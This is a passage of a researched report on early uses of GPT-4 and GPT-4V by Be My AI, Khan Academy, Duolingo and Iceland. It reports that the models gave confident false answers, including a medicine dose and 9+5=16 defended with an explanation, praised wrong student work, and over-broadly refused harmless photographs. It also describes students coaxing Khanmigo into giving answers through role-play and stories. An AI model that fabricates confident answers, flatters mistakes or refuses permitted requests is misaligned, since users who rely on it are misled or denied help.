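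The other studies of GPT-4V don't provide an everyday error rate either. Xie's team wanted to understand how people used the app, and recruited participants through personal contacts. The social media posts they collected date from September 2023 to March 2024, before Be My AI switched to a newer model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. The interviews probably concern GPT-4V too, though the papers don't date them.

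### Error rates on later models

The best figures on everyday use come from Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They used GPT-4o to build an app resembling Be My AI and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each, between October and December 2024. The participants produced 551 diary entries, most with ratings of their satisfaction and their trust in the information. The researchers then compared the app's output with the photographs.

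The first descriptions were very good, and 91.8% contained nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions answerable from the photographs, GPT-4o answered 56.6% fully and correctly. It gave some false information in response to 22.2% and declined to answer 10.8%. The remainder were mostly correct but incomplete answers and technical failures.

People asked about text most, but it was the weakest area. Of the 156 answers about text and graphics, 54 (34.6%) contained false information, including wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 100 mg confused with 200 mg. In a question that wasn't about text, a man asked whether his cheese had blue mould. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some.

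Two features of the study make the model look better than it might in ordinary use. The researchers had told GPT-4o to limit its first description to one sentence, which left little room for made-up details, while Be My AI usually described a scene at length. They also calculated the 22.2% error rate for answers using only questions that could be answered from the photograph. This excluded 77 of the 626 questions participants asked, including those where the photograph missed its subject. The researchers noted that when text was unreadable, the model still tried to give confident-sounding answers.

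Participants gave the app's information one of the two lowest trust ratings in 26 of 446 completed entries, or about 6%. An entry could include several answers or none, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 22.2%. Still, the gap is what you would expect if people missed many of the errors. Low ratings usually followed a mistake that someone had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person.

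Garg's team measured the effect of poor photographs more directly. They took 1,859 VizWiz pictures of household products and asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, to identify each product in detail. An answer failed if it got an important detail wrong, such as the brand or flavour. GPT-4.1 did best overall:

| Fault in the photograph | Number of photographs | Correct answers from GPT-4.1 |
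|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% |
| More than one fault | 670 | 69.4% |

The researchers had discarded any picture in which they couldn't identify the product themselves, so unusable photographs don't explain the errors. A sighted volunteer could probably have named most of these products. The results show that the difficulty with framing reported by Be My AI's early users persisted in a much later model, and that a test using only clear pictures would have missed it. They don't measure GPT-4V's accuracy in 2023.

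Live video might help, since a model could tell someone to move the camera before they settle on a picture. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied such a service with blind and visually impaired people in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' summary, it handled simple questions about static scenes well but failed in changing scenes where people wanted spatial guidance.

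## Why did faces disappear from the descriptions, and what did testers change?

In the first months of the trial, Be My AI described people as freely as it described menus and kitchens. Then OpenAI began obscuring faces, and for about a week in September 2023 the app rejected many photographs that included a person. It resumed describing people on 19 September, six days before OpenAI released image input widely.

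A model can describe what is visible in a face, such as a beard or a smile. It can also name the person or infer what the picture doesn't settle, such as age, ethnicity or mood. Testers mainly wanted description, and many welcomed some inference too. OpenAI was more worried about inference and naming, but blurring a face prevents all three.

### From blurred faces to blocked photographs

The public first heard of the problem in July 2023 from a New York Times report, which Deccan Herald reprinted as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who runs an employment agency in New Zealand, had found a picture on social media captioned "woman with blond hair looking happy". GPT-4 described her as wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask about her shoes. Later, the app stopped describing faces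 to him and displayed a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons.

Neither company published the date of the change. Testers discussed it at length in the comments under AppleVis' podcast *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023). One pointed out that the podcast, from 4 May, included descriptions of facial features, so the blurring probably began between then and July. Another, who was in contact with Be My Eyes, wrote in August that faces were blurred before the photograph reached the model. The app could still describe clothes and surroundings.

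In early September the app briefly described faces again for some testers. Around the 12th the restrictions became much tighter. David Redmond, writing for the Irish charity Vision Ireland, reported that the app had gone from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one. On AppleVis, one user couldn't get a description of a graduation ceremony, and a woman couldn't get one of a funnel cake, apparently because she was in the picture holding it. The blocking was also inconsistent. One man found that the app described some of his family photographs and rejected others. To get around the blocking, people tried switching off Wi-Fi, disguising their location and uploading pictures to Dropbox first.

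Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with a statement to users, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company called OpenAI's privacy concerns legitimate but sided with the testers on describing faces. It said it was not asking for identification, which raised harder legal questions, and warned that it might not be able to restore facial descriptions fully in the short term. The descriptions returned the next morning. When Redmond asked the chief executive why, he confirmed only that the feature was working.

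The most likely explanation is Be My Eyes' new terms of service, which took effect for existing users on 18 September. Users now consent to the processing of their own faces, "including in ways that may be considered biometric scanning", and promise that anyone else they intentionally photograph has consented too. The terms had applied to new users since 4 September, so the company had drafted them before the worst week of blocking. Its legal expert had been in talks with OpenAI since at least August, according to the tester who was in contact with the company. The mid-September protests probably didn't produce the solution, though they may have sped it up.

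### OpenAI's reasons

The legal risk was the most concrete. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as face scans. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* reports thousands of lawsuits under the act, with claims in the billions of dollars. The state's supreme court held that a violation counts as harm in itself and that damages accrue with every scan. Be My AI was producing thousands of descriptions a day, and most people in the photographs had no contract with either company.

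It is less clear that describing a face breaks this law. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) explains that a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against Meta because the face scan couldn't be used to identify the plaintiff. That ruling helps a service that only describes people, but it came after the dispute over Be My AI. OpenAI might also have found such an argument awkward to rely on, because its model could identify some people.

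Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that the people the model could identify were primarily public figures, such as those with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Altman but not other OpenAI employees, so it was worse at naming strangers in the street than services built to search the internet for a face. Agarwal also worried that the model might mistake one well-known technology executive for another, an error a blind user would have little chance of noticing. OpenAI was also preparing the same model for everyone, so a person with bad intentions would have been able to identify faces just as a blind tester could.

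Other companies were cautious too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Google's chatbot Bard refused to comment on pictures of people, famous or not, and deleted them. Microsoft's Bing blurred faces but then suggested ways to look the person up elsewhere.

OpenAI was concerned that the model's inferences about people would be biased. When red teamers showed an early version of GPT-4V a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, it talked about her body weight. OpenAI also tested how well the model recognised gender, race and age, and reported similar accuracy across groups. It still decided to have the model refuse most such requests, reasoning that even a tool that is equally accurate for every group can do harm, depending on how people use it.

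### The testers' reasons

OpenAI itself made the argument for equal access, saying that testers were asking for what a sighted person can learn "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". Redmond compared the question to guide dogs in taxis, where a blind passenger's right to travel with the dog has long outweighed the driver's objection. He didn't think society had yet decided whether the same should hold for faces.

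A sighted person's glance leaves no copy, but the app sends a photograph to two companies. In August, one tester on AppleVis wrote that he wasn't comfortable with OpenAI storing his face and that other people shouldn't be either. Some replied that the companies could simply delete the pictures after describing them. By September, the first tester was calling the blocking of faces discrimination.

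The most persuasive comments were about family and partners. A blind woman told AppleVis that she and her blind boyfriend in another country had been sending each other selfies "like every couple". A man had been going through old wedding and honeymoon photographs with his wife. Another man, who had lost his sight fairly recently, used the app on a picture of a family gathering the day before his wedding. He remembered what his relatives looked like, so he could identify them from the descriptions. After the wedding the app blocked his photographs, and he felt excluded from the conversation about them until the feature came back.

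His case suggests that descriptions can largely, but not fully, replace names when the user already knows the people. He also said he would love to train the app to recognise individuals, so at least some testers wanted more than Be My Eyes was asking for.

Some testers also wanted the app to infer people's ancestry and gender, the kinds of judgement OpenAI was wary of. One posted a description from before the blocking in which the app guessed that a man was of European or North American descent and a woman of East Asian descent. Another tester called the description lovely. A third was annoyed that the app avoided saying whether someone was a man or a woman unless he asked.

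### What the 98% refusal rate covers

In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI reported that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person and reduce its accuracy on these requests to 0%. OpenAI tested this with pictures of celebrities and members of Congress, and used pictures of employees to stand in for private individuals.

The model presumably scored 0% because it declined to choose. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple-choice questions with five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The result measures how reliably OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, not whether it could recognise faces, and a cleverer prompt might still have got a name out of it.

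The test also covered only direct requests, such as "Who is this?", so it wouldn't detect names the model gives unprompted. Redmond said that the app had once given him someone's name without his asking. He didn't say who it was or whether the name could have come from a caption or name badge, so this may not have been facial recognition.

The figure also doesn't measure the problem the testers were complaining about, because a system that rejected every photograph of a person would score 100%. To find out whether the compromise worked for blind users, OpenAI would have needed to measure how often the model refused harmless questions, such as whether someone was smiling, and it published no such figure. It didn't say how many pictures it used or whether the results applied to the version inside Be My AI.

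OpenAI reported an even higher refusal rate, 100%, for requests to make what it calls ungrounded inferences, such as guessing someone's personality type from a photograph. It described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it wanted to make them more precise.

### What Be My AI may say about people

Under the compromise in the system card, Be My Eyes' product could describe the features of faces and people but not identify anyone by name. OpenAI's general policy for GPT-4V was to refuse requests about identity and sensitive traits such as age and race. The company left open whether blind people should get special consideration.

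After the release, the app does seem to have described people's appearance. The descriptions and interviews that Xie and colleagues collected include gender, ages such as "late twenties or early thirties", ethnicity and cheerful expressions. One participant enjoyed hearing that her friend was East Asian, because a blind person doesn't always know. But eight of the 14 participants had problems with accuracy or tact. The app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. It called someone "an old woman" because her hair was grey, and the participant who reported this would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". So OpenAI was right to expect mistakes when the model inferred traits, though the examples in the study are fairly mild.

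The rules have changed little since. As of August 2026, Be My Eyes says on its help page that the app can describe pictures containing faces but can't identify people or give detailed information about them. The app doesn't describe faces for users in Illinois. The company believes its descriptions comply with the state's law but doesn't want to risk a lawsuit that could endanger the service elsewhere.

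The terms that Be My Eyes introduced in February 2026 keep the consent clause in nearly the same wording as in 2023, so it presumably applied in 2025 as well. Read literally, it forbids a blind person to photograph a stranger at a party and ask what they look like, unless the stranger agrees first. Yet testers had asked for help finding out what people they meet look like. The clause also makes the blind user responsible for getting permission. One change favours the people in the pictures, because the 2023 terms let Be My Eyes use images to develop artificial intelligence products, whereas the 2026 terms limit it to improving its own services.

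People use Be My Eyes to check their own appearance. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises an article by one of them, the blind journalist Milagros Costabel. She worries that a model trained on conventional standards of beauty may be a poor judge of how someone looks, a concern that barely came up in 2023.

### What was new to OpenAI

OpenAI probably didn't need testers to discover that GPT-4 could recognise faces. Agarwal said the ability to analyse images was not "unexpected", because the company had trained the model on pictures and text from the internet. She also pointed out that software for recognising celebrities already existed.

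Blind people had also shown interest in facial recognition before GPT-4. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) recounts how Facebook developed automatic picture descriptions for blind users. Facial recognition was among the features its research participants asked for most. The company held it back to protect other users' privacy, then introduced it to name only people who had opted in.

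The testers showed how useful a description of a person was even without a name, and what users lost when it was taken away. Participants in earlier research could say what they would like to have, but the Be My AI testers had used detailed descriptions for weeks or months before losing them, so they could report what they had stopped doing, like swapping selfies or going through wedding pictures. They also discovered that a safeguard aimed at faces could make the app useless for describing a cake or a graduation. OpenAI cited the benefits to blind users as its reason for allowing descriptions, and mentioned the "many impassioned comments" that Be My Eyes had received. That is good evidence that testers influenced the policy, even if the timing depended on lawyers.

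It is harder to say how widely they felt this, since nobody published a count and upset people are more likely to post on a forum. One newcomer to the app wrote on AppleVis that he didn't really care about faces for now.

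## What did Khan Academy learn about GPT-4 as a tutor?

OpenAI approached Khan Academy for help with exam questions, and in their first video call it showed Khan and DiCerbo GPT-4 answering one from Advanced Placement biology. In the College Board podcast episode *Sal Khan*, Khan recalls asking the model why the other options were wrong and getting an explanation. In the AI for Education webinar *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, DiCerbo also remembers being struck that it could both answer correctly and explain its answers. OpenAI's multiple-choice exam scores don't measure the ability to explain an answer.

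Khan soon tried things OpenAI hadn't asked about, such as having GPT-4 rewrite the Declaration of Independence in the style of Donald Trump and then Dr. Seuss. It invented facts and made embarrassing mistakes in maths, but he found its command of tone incredible. Science fiction had led him to expect a machine that was good with facts but had no feel for subtlety.

Khan also asked whether the model worked in languages other than English, and OpenAI said it didn't. He wrote to it in Bengali, his family's language, and it replied in Bengali. When he sent Brockman a screenshot, Brockman said OpenAI had since tested it and it seemed to speak every language. If Khan remembers this correctly, he noticed the ability before OpenAI did. But he was speaking about three years later, and GPT-3 could already translate several languages, so perhaps OpenAI was surprised by how many GPT-4 could handle. OpenAI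 reported the model's ability in other languages in its launch documents.

Khan made a more useful observation for teaching in Axios' *Sal Khan explains why GPT-4 is ready to be a tutor* (April 2023). He said GPT-3.5 could help answer many maths questions but couldn't break a problem into steps the way GPT-4 could, which a tutor has to do. He gave no test results, but OpenAI had compared the two models mainly on whether their answers were right, so this was new information about how they differed.

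### Who wrote the Socratic instruction?

Khan and DiCerbo didn't want students to have a machine that answered questions. According to DiCerbo, they told OpenAI so within a couple of hours, and OpenAI's staff offered to teach them how to instruct the model. The staff wrote about three sentences telling the model, as she remembers it, that it was a Socratic tutor, that the user was a student, and that it should help the student find the answer without giving it away. GPT-4 immediately acted more like a tutor, though with plenty of errors.

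DiCerbo gives the same account on CRAFTED., a podcast about building products, where she calls it "our first lesson in prompt engineering". Education Week (2025) quotes her reciting the instruction without saying who wrote it. Khan gives a different account, saying that he told the model to be an empathetic tutor, like the teacher Robin Williams plays in *Dead Poets Society*, and didn't expect it to work.

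Both accounts could be right, since DiCerbo and Khan got access on the same day and could each have tried something. DiCerbo's is the better evidence for the Socratic wording, because she has told it at least twice with the same main points and it credits another organisation. So Khan Academy wanted a tutor that withheld answers, and OpenAI already knew how to ask for one. The Socratic sample on OpenAI's launch page may have come from this exchange, though neither DiCerbo nor Khan says so.

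Three sentences of instructions weren't enough for a product. Early on, Khan Academy's staff wrote "do not give the answer" in capital letters in the prompt, and Khan added that the fate of the world depended on it. DiCerbo says this made the model follow the instruction better, which she found "insane". Later models followed instructions better without such pleas.

Students looked for ways around the rule against giving answers. Khanmigo let them chat with simulated historical figures, and some tried to get Pythagoras to do their maths homework. Others tried to extract the answers by writing stories. Khan Academy had to strengthen its instructions across the whole site, including in activities unrelated to maths.

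The staff also found that GPT-4 could do worse with a long instruction than with a short one. When they asked it to comment on every aspect of an essay at once, it skipped different parts of the instruction each time. They replaced the single prompt with five, covering the introduction, evidence, structure, conclusion and style, and ran them one after another. Former English teachers on the staff supplied the criteria for each.

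### Nine plus five is sixteen

The failure DiCerbo remembers best is that GPT-4 kept giving 16 as the answer to 9 + 5, along with an explanation of why. Staff wondered how they could release it. Students might forgive a simple slip more readily than an error backed by an explanation, and those who most needed help would be the least able to challenge the error.

Shortly after launch, Khan said in Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids* that his team had seen the early model produce wrong maths and had looked for workarounds. They also told OpenAI, whose developers found badly labelled maths in the training data. The problem was fixed, and Khan said GPT-4 was now much better at maths.

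If Khan's account is right, a partner's complaint led OpenAI to a fault in data that no outsider could inspect. A low score on an ordinary benchmark might not have prompted anyone to look for the cause. But Khan is the only source for the story, and OpenAI's launch documents don't mention it. Gizmodo doesn't say what the labels were, how many were wrong, or at which stage of training OpenAI used them. Perhaps someone had marked wrong answers as correct. Training on such examples could teach a model to defend incorrect arithmetic, which would fit DiCerbo's anecdote, but neither she nor Khan connects the two.

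The repair can't have been complete, because Khan wrote on launch day, in *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, that even the newest AI could still make errors in maths. OpenAI's *Khan Academy* said that participants in the Khanmigo pilot would be watching for them. DiCerbo's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* later gave a reason for the errors that better labels wouldn't remove, which is that a language model predicts which numbers are likely to come next, and the most likely number isn't always the right one.

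### Working out the answer in private

Khan Academy first tried telling GPT-4 to think step by step, which other developers were also finding useful, and it helped a little. The team then had the model write what DiCerbo calls "AI thoughts", text hidden from the student, before replying. *Scaling AI in Education* (Jansepar, 2024), a talk by Khan Academy's director of AI and learning, describes a version that uses the model twice for each reply.

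Take an equation that Gizmodo saw Khanmigo tackle, 3x + 7(x − 4) = 5, and suppose a student answers x = 0.9.

1. The software sends the model the problem and the student's answer. If the problem comes from Khan Academy's own collection, it adds the correct answer and a worked solution.
2. The model privately solves the equation. Multiplying out the brackets gives 3x + 7x − 28 = 5, so 10x = 33 and x = 3.3.
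3. It then writes down how the student might have reached 0.9. Multiplying only the x by 7, and leaving the 4 alone, gives 3x + 7x − 4 = 5, so 10x = 9.
4. The software passes these notes back to the model in a second request, which asks how it would tutor this student. The model might now ask, "What does the 7 multiply inside the brackets?"

A student who answered −2.3 would need a different question. That answer comes from writing +28 instead of −28, so the student knew to multiply both terms but got the sign wrong. A tutor given only the fact that the answer was wrong couldn't tell these two students apart.

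The method works because a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far. If its reply opens with "Well done" or "Not quite", the model has to judge the student's answer before it has done the algebra. Doing the algebra in front of the student would give away the answer and break the Socratic rule, so the model does it in private notes first.

Jansepar showed a similar case in his talk, in which a student had multiplied out a bracket by −4 incorrectly. ChatGPT said this was correct, whereas Khanmigo identified the mistake and went back to it. Jansepar had picked the example to promote Khanmigo, so it shows what the method can do but not how often it works.

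He says the method improved performance "dramatically", and Khan Academy's 2024 blog post *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* says "significantly", but neither gives a figure. It is also unclear how much of this Khan Academy had worked out by launch. Khan told Axios in April 2023 that Khanmigo had a "secret sauce" for avoiding maths errors, but the 2024 post lists writing out the student's possible routes among recent improvements.

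### A hundred tutoring examples

Khan Academy also helped train the model. Jansepar says a few members of its content team worked inside OpenAI on reinforcement learning, using about a hundred examples of maths tutoring. He also discussed this with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, and the episode's programme notes list Khan Academy's contribution to GPT-4's RLHF and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

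A hundred examples is very few for teaching a model mathematics. They could more plausibly teach it a tutoring style, such as asking one question and then waiting, which GPT-4 could already do when told to. Neither source compares the model before and after.

Jansepar mentions the training after describing the March launch, so it may have affected only a later version of GPT-4. If the training came earlier, Khan Academy helped create some of the tutoring skill that users found in GPT-4 at launch, and its enthusiasm about that skill is weaker evidence of what the model could do without that training.

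### Harder than doing the sums

By spring 2024 Khanmigo was sending numerical problems to a calculator program instead of relying on the language model. This could add five or six seconds to a reply, so the screen showed "doing math" while students waited. When DiCerbo asked a girl sitting next to her whether that was too long, the girl said no, because she sometimes took a while to do maths too.

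A calculator can't judge a student's reasoning, though. Khan gives the example of a student who enters 0.33 when the answer is one third, which is close but not exactly right. DiCerbo found that the AI had a "positivity bias" and would say "great job" to a student on the wrong track. GPT-4 is known to accept users' false statements, and in tutoring this tendency leads it to praise mistakes.

Existing maths benchmarks tested only whether a model could solve problems itself, so Khan Academy assembled and released about 180 tutoring conversations, together with a paper, to let developers check whether a model correctly tells students if they are right or wrong. OpenAI's launch documents hadn't scored this skill.

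In Khan Academy's own comparisons, OpenAI's models did best on these tasks. Khanmigo, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, was also much better at catching mistakes than GPT-4o alone. That is plausible given the private notes and worked solutions. But an outside test would be more convincing, because Khan Academy built both the test and the product, and used the test to find and correct Khanmigo's most common mistakes.

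Staff also read a large set of real conversations and found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had human-written steps, hints and solutions to consult, so it was less reliable on problems that students brought from elsewhere. Asked whether students were told this, DiCerbo said Khan Academy explained it mostly outside the product, in blog posts and through staff who work with school districts. Students who typed in a homework question therefore might not know that Khanmigo was less reliable on it.

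The review also showed that Khanmigo had trouble with graphics, so Khan Academy wrote text descriptions of all of them. In April 2023, Khanmigo hadn't supported problems with diagrams at all.

Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at Hobart High School in Indiana, tried Khanmigo when it first came out. She liked its encouraging tone, but her students found it frustrating and it sometimes made mistakes, according to WSB-TV. Khan has since told the College Board that error rates in maths and in judging students' answers are below 5%, and in many cases below 1%, and that his own is probably higher. His figures came from Khan Academy's internal test cases, run on models several generations newer than the GPT-4 of March 2023.

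### What students and teachers asked for

In Khan Academy's early tests, students asked GPT-4 why they should learn something at all. They could tell it their interests and get an answer based on them, DiCerbo said in OpenAI's launch story. A textbook can't tailor its reasons for learning algebra to a reader who cares about football. Students were still praising these personalized answers a year later, Khan told Masters of Scale, a business podcast.

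But in the same interview he estimated that only about 20% of students took to Khanmigo immediately. Many others had trouble saying what they didn't understand. For example, a student who loses a minus sign has to notice the mistake before they can ask about it. Teachers told Khan that learning to put such questions into words was valuable in itself, and he blamed schools for not teaching it. He may be right about schools, but students' difficulty was still a problem for Khanmigo, which depended on their questions.

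Some teachers turned down help that Khan Academy had expected them to want. Its writing coach took students from brainstorming to an outline and then a draft. A good number of teachers liked the feedback on drafts but wanted to do the earlier stages with students themselves. This surprised DiCerbo, who considers those stages important. She concluded that technology runs into trouble in classrooms when it takes over something teachers see as a key part of their job.

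### The trial in Tennessee

None of this established whether students learned more with Khanmigo. The best evidence comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a working paper on a randomised trial that ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026.

The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades carried on as before, which in 14 of the schools included using other maths software without a conversational AI. The researchers compared the students' results on MAP, a standard test the district gave all its students each term.

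Students in the Khan Academy grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term. Over a school year the benefit was about 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.08 in the second year alone. The second-year gain would move a median student nationally to about the 53rd percentile. The first year showed no clear effect, although the difference between the two years could be chance. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per student per year, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15.

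The researchers assigned the practice and the tutor together, so the trial can't measure what Khanmigo added. Oreopoulos and Low write, "Nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it." Two results suggest that Khanmigo added little. The gain per hour of practice, 0.007 standard deviations, falls within the range that earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted more did not, after the researchers accounted for skills mastered. That comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between the students could have distorted it.

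They also looked at how 563 students used Khanmigo in the second year. Almost all of them, 96%, sent it at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly short:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
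| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

The first row is hard to interpret because a student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible or may be doing what a Socratic tutor asks. The third row is more informative. Only about one message in seven contained a question or any reasoning about the maths.

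Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many students first tried to make Khanmigo give them the answer, and largely stopped using it when it refused. Khan Academy had worked hard to get GPT-4 to refuse, but the refusals seem to have put students off.

Dropping the rule would probably be worse. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutor-like guidance did not have this harmful effect. Khan Academy's decision in its first hours with the model therefore looks sound, even though it made the product less popular.

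Barshay concludes that Khanmigo "didn't add anything", but the researchers say they can't rule out some contribution where students did engage with it. The trial is also an imperfect test of GPT-4. Barshay says the Tennessee classrooms used a 2023 version of Khanmigo, but by the time of the trial Khan Academy had been moving it to newer models such as GPT-4o. Students made little use of Khanmigo even with a stronger model, so GPT-4's mathematical errors are unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

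### A capable tutor and a reluctant student

Khan Academy had mostly tested whether the model could do what a tutor does, such as explaining a step, spotting an error or withholding an answer. Learning also depends on the student, who has to ask for help, think about the tutor's questions and remember the method later. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student, but most students didn't use it that way.

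Other experiments that Oreopoulos and Low review support the first half of his remark. In one, by Kestin and colleagues, Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-run class and another from a purpose-built AI tutor. Judging by a test straight afterwards, they learned roughly twice as much from the tutor. In that experiment, the tutor taught the lesson, so students didn't have to decide whether to ask it for help. The Tennessee students were also younger, aged 11 to 14, and had fallen behind.

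Before the trial's results came out, Khan had already conceded to Barnum (2026), in *Why Sal Khan’s AI revolution hasn’t happened yet, according to Sal Khan*, that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for a lot of students. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for people to ask for help, which most wouldn't do.

Khan still welcomed the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the most important number is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated benefit of taking part for the whole second year. Many students left the remedial sessions during the trial as their maths improved, but the researchers kept them in the main calculation, which diluted the effect. Khan also points out that the trial compared Khan Academy with other software rather than with no help.

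Both points are reasonable, but the 0.14 is less solid than he suggests. The researchers took the second-year effect for all students and scaled it up according to how much of the year students had spent in the sessions. They didn't isolate the students who stayed for the entire year, as he says. Their method assumes that students stopped benefiting when they left, so if some of the benefit lasted, the true figure is lower. The estimate also covers Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so it doesn't show that the tutor itself helped. Khan accepts that students seldom used the tutor and blames its design, which left them to open it themselves.

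Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to work within its practice problems. If a student asks for help before trying a problem, it gives little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem with the student. Khan also plans to let a corrected answer count towards the number of correct answers a student needs, even if Khanmigo helped with it. Schools can turn the tutor off.

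An earlier, smaller change is a reason for caution. On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, which saved students a click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, including after mistakes.

A different kind of conversation might do more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona could talk to aloud through a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of them used it for at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who studied it, thinks the familiar voice made students want to use it. But teachers chose and assigned the problems, which may explain much of the use. Only 6% of the students spent half an hour a week on it.

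Khan Academy now judges changes to Khanmigo partly by whether a student gets the next problem right after help. This is quick to measure but can overstate learning. In a companion experiment with a single class, Oreopoulos and Low found that AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports its most encouraging delayed results when AI help was built into practice that students had to master before moving on. These gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on the first exercise the students had practised.

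## What did Duolingo, Morgan Stanley, Stripe and the Icelandic team learn?

Duolingo, like Khan Academy, wanted GPT-4 to teach, but in a narrower role. The Icelandic volunteers wanted it to write their language correctly, while Morgan Stanley and Stripe wanted it to read large amounts of text for their staff. These four partners have published much less about their work than Khan Academy. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's customer stories, and only the Icelandic one shows GPT-4 making a mistake.

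### Conversation without a script

According to Fortune (2024), Duolingo had been working with OpenAI since September 2022. That fits the start of the customer preview, so Duolingo may well have had access to GPT-4 for six months before launch, although they could have started with an older model.

Duolingo's earlier chat feature followed scripts for stock scenes, such as ordering food or buying a plane ticket, so learners couldn't talk about basketball instead. For Role Play, staff still write the scenario and opening message, and match the scenario to the learner's place in the course. They also "tell the model where to take the conversation", as Duolingo put it at launch. GPT-4 then generates its replies to the learner. A few plain-language instructions therefore replaced a script that had to anticipate what learners would say. The technology writer Bernard Marr reports that the characters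 have personalities and backstories, which learners discover by talking to them.

Explain My Answer had less room for error. Suppose a learner translates "I am tired" as *yo soy cansado*. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", and tiredness takes *estar*, so the correct sentence is *yo estoy cansado*. An explanation of how adjectives change with gender would be accurate but wouldn't address the mistake. OpenAI reports that Duolingo had found explaining mistakes difficult even with GPT-3, because a single wrong term could teach the concept incorrectly. Peterson, the lead engineer, said GPT-4 gave his team "far more confidence" in the accuracy of the explanations.

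He also said GPT-4 took them from zero to 95% very quickly, and they then tuned data by hand to get the last 5%. The percentages are figurative, but they suggest that his engineers spent less time building features and more time testing them and improving their data.

Duolingo staff reviewed the explanations for accuracy and tone. Learners could rate each explanation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to TechRadar's *Duolingo's new GPT-4 AI will happily explain why your Spanish is wrong*. Duolingo also planned to judge quality by how much further explanation a learner needed before going back to the lesson.

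Only Duolingo's staff review could reliably catch a plausible but false explanation. Learners who ask why an answer was wrong usually don't know the rule, so a thumbs-up from them mostly means the explanation was clear. A learner who returns quickly to the lesson may have understood the explanation or given up on it. Duolingo admitted the AI would make mistakes, but it didn't publish how often its reviewers found them.

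At first the features were only for English speakers learning Spanish or French on Apple devices, although Duolingo taught 40 languages. OpenAI's story doesn't explain the choice, and neither do GPT-4's test scores. On the translated version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, OpenAI reported 84.0% for Spanish and 83.6% for French, but also 84.1% for Italian and 83.7% for German. The constraint was more likely staffing, since each new language needed people who could write scenarios, check explanations and do the hand-tuning.

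OpenAI's launch documents contained no test of free conversation with a learner or of grammar explanations. OpenAI's launch page did describe the general method, in which developers set the model's style and task in the system message. Duolingo found that this worked well enough to replace its scripts. Tech & Learning's *What is Duolingo Max?* notes that users had long asked for more feedback on their answers, so the demand for explanations was not a discovery.

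### Correct answers in faulty Icelandic

The Icelandic project grew out of a visit to American technology companies in May 2022, when the president and several ministers met Altman. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023), published on launch day, said the 40 volunteers had been working "for the past few weeks". They must therefore have started in early 2023, months after OpenAI finished the main training, and had little time to affect the version it released.

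*The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, says the project was meant partly to estimate how much work it would take for a model to understand and write a small language, as a guide for others.

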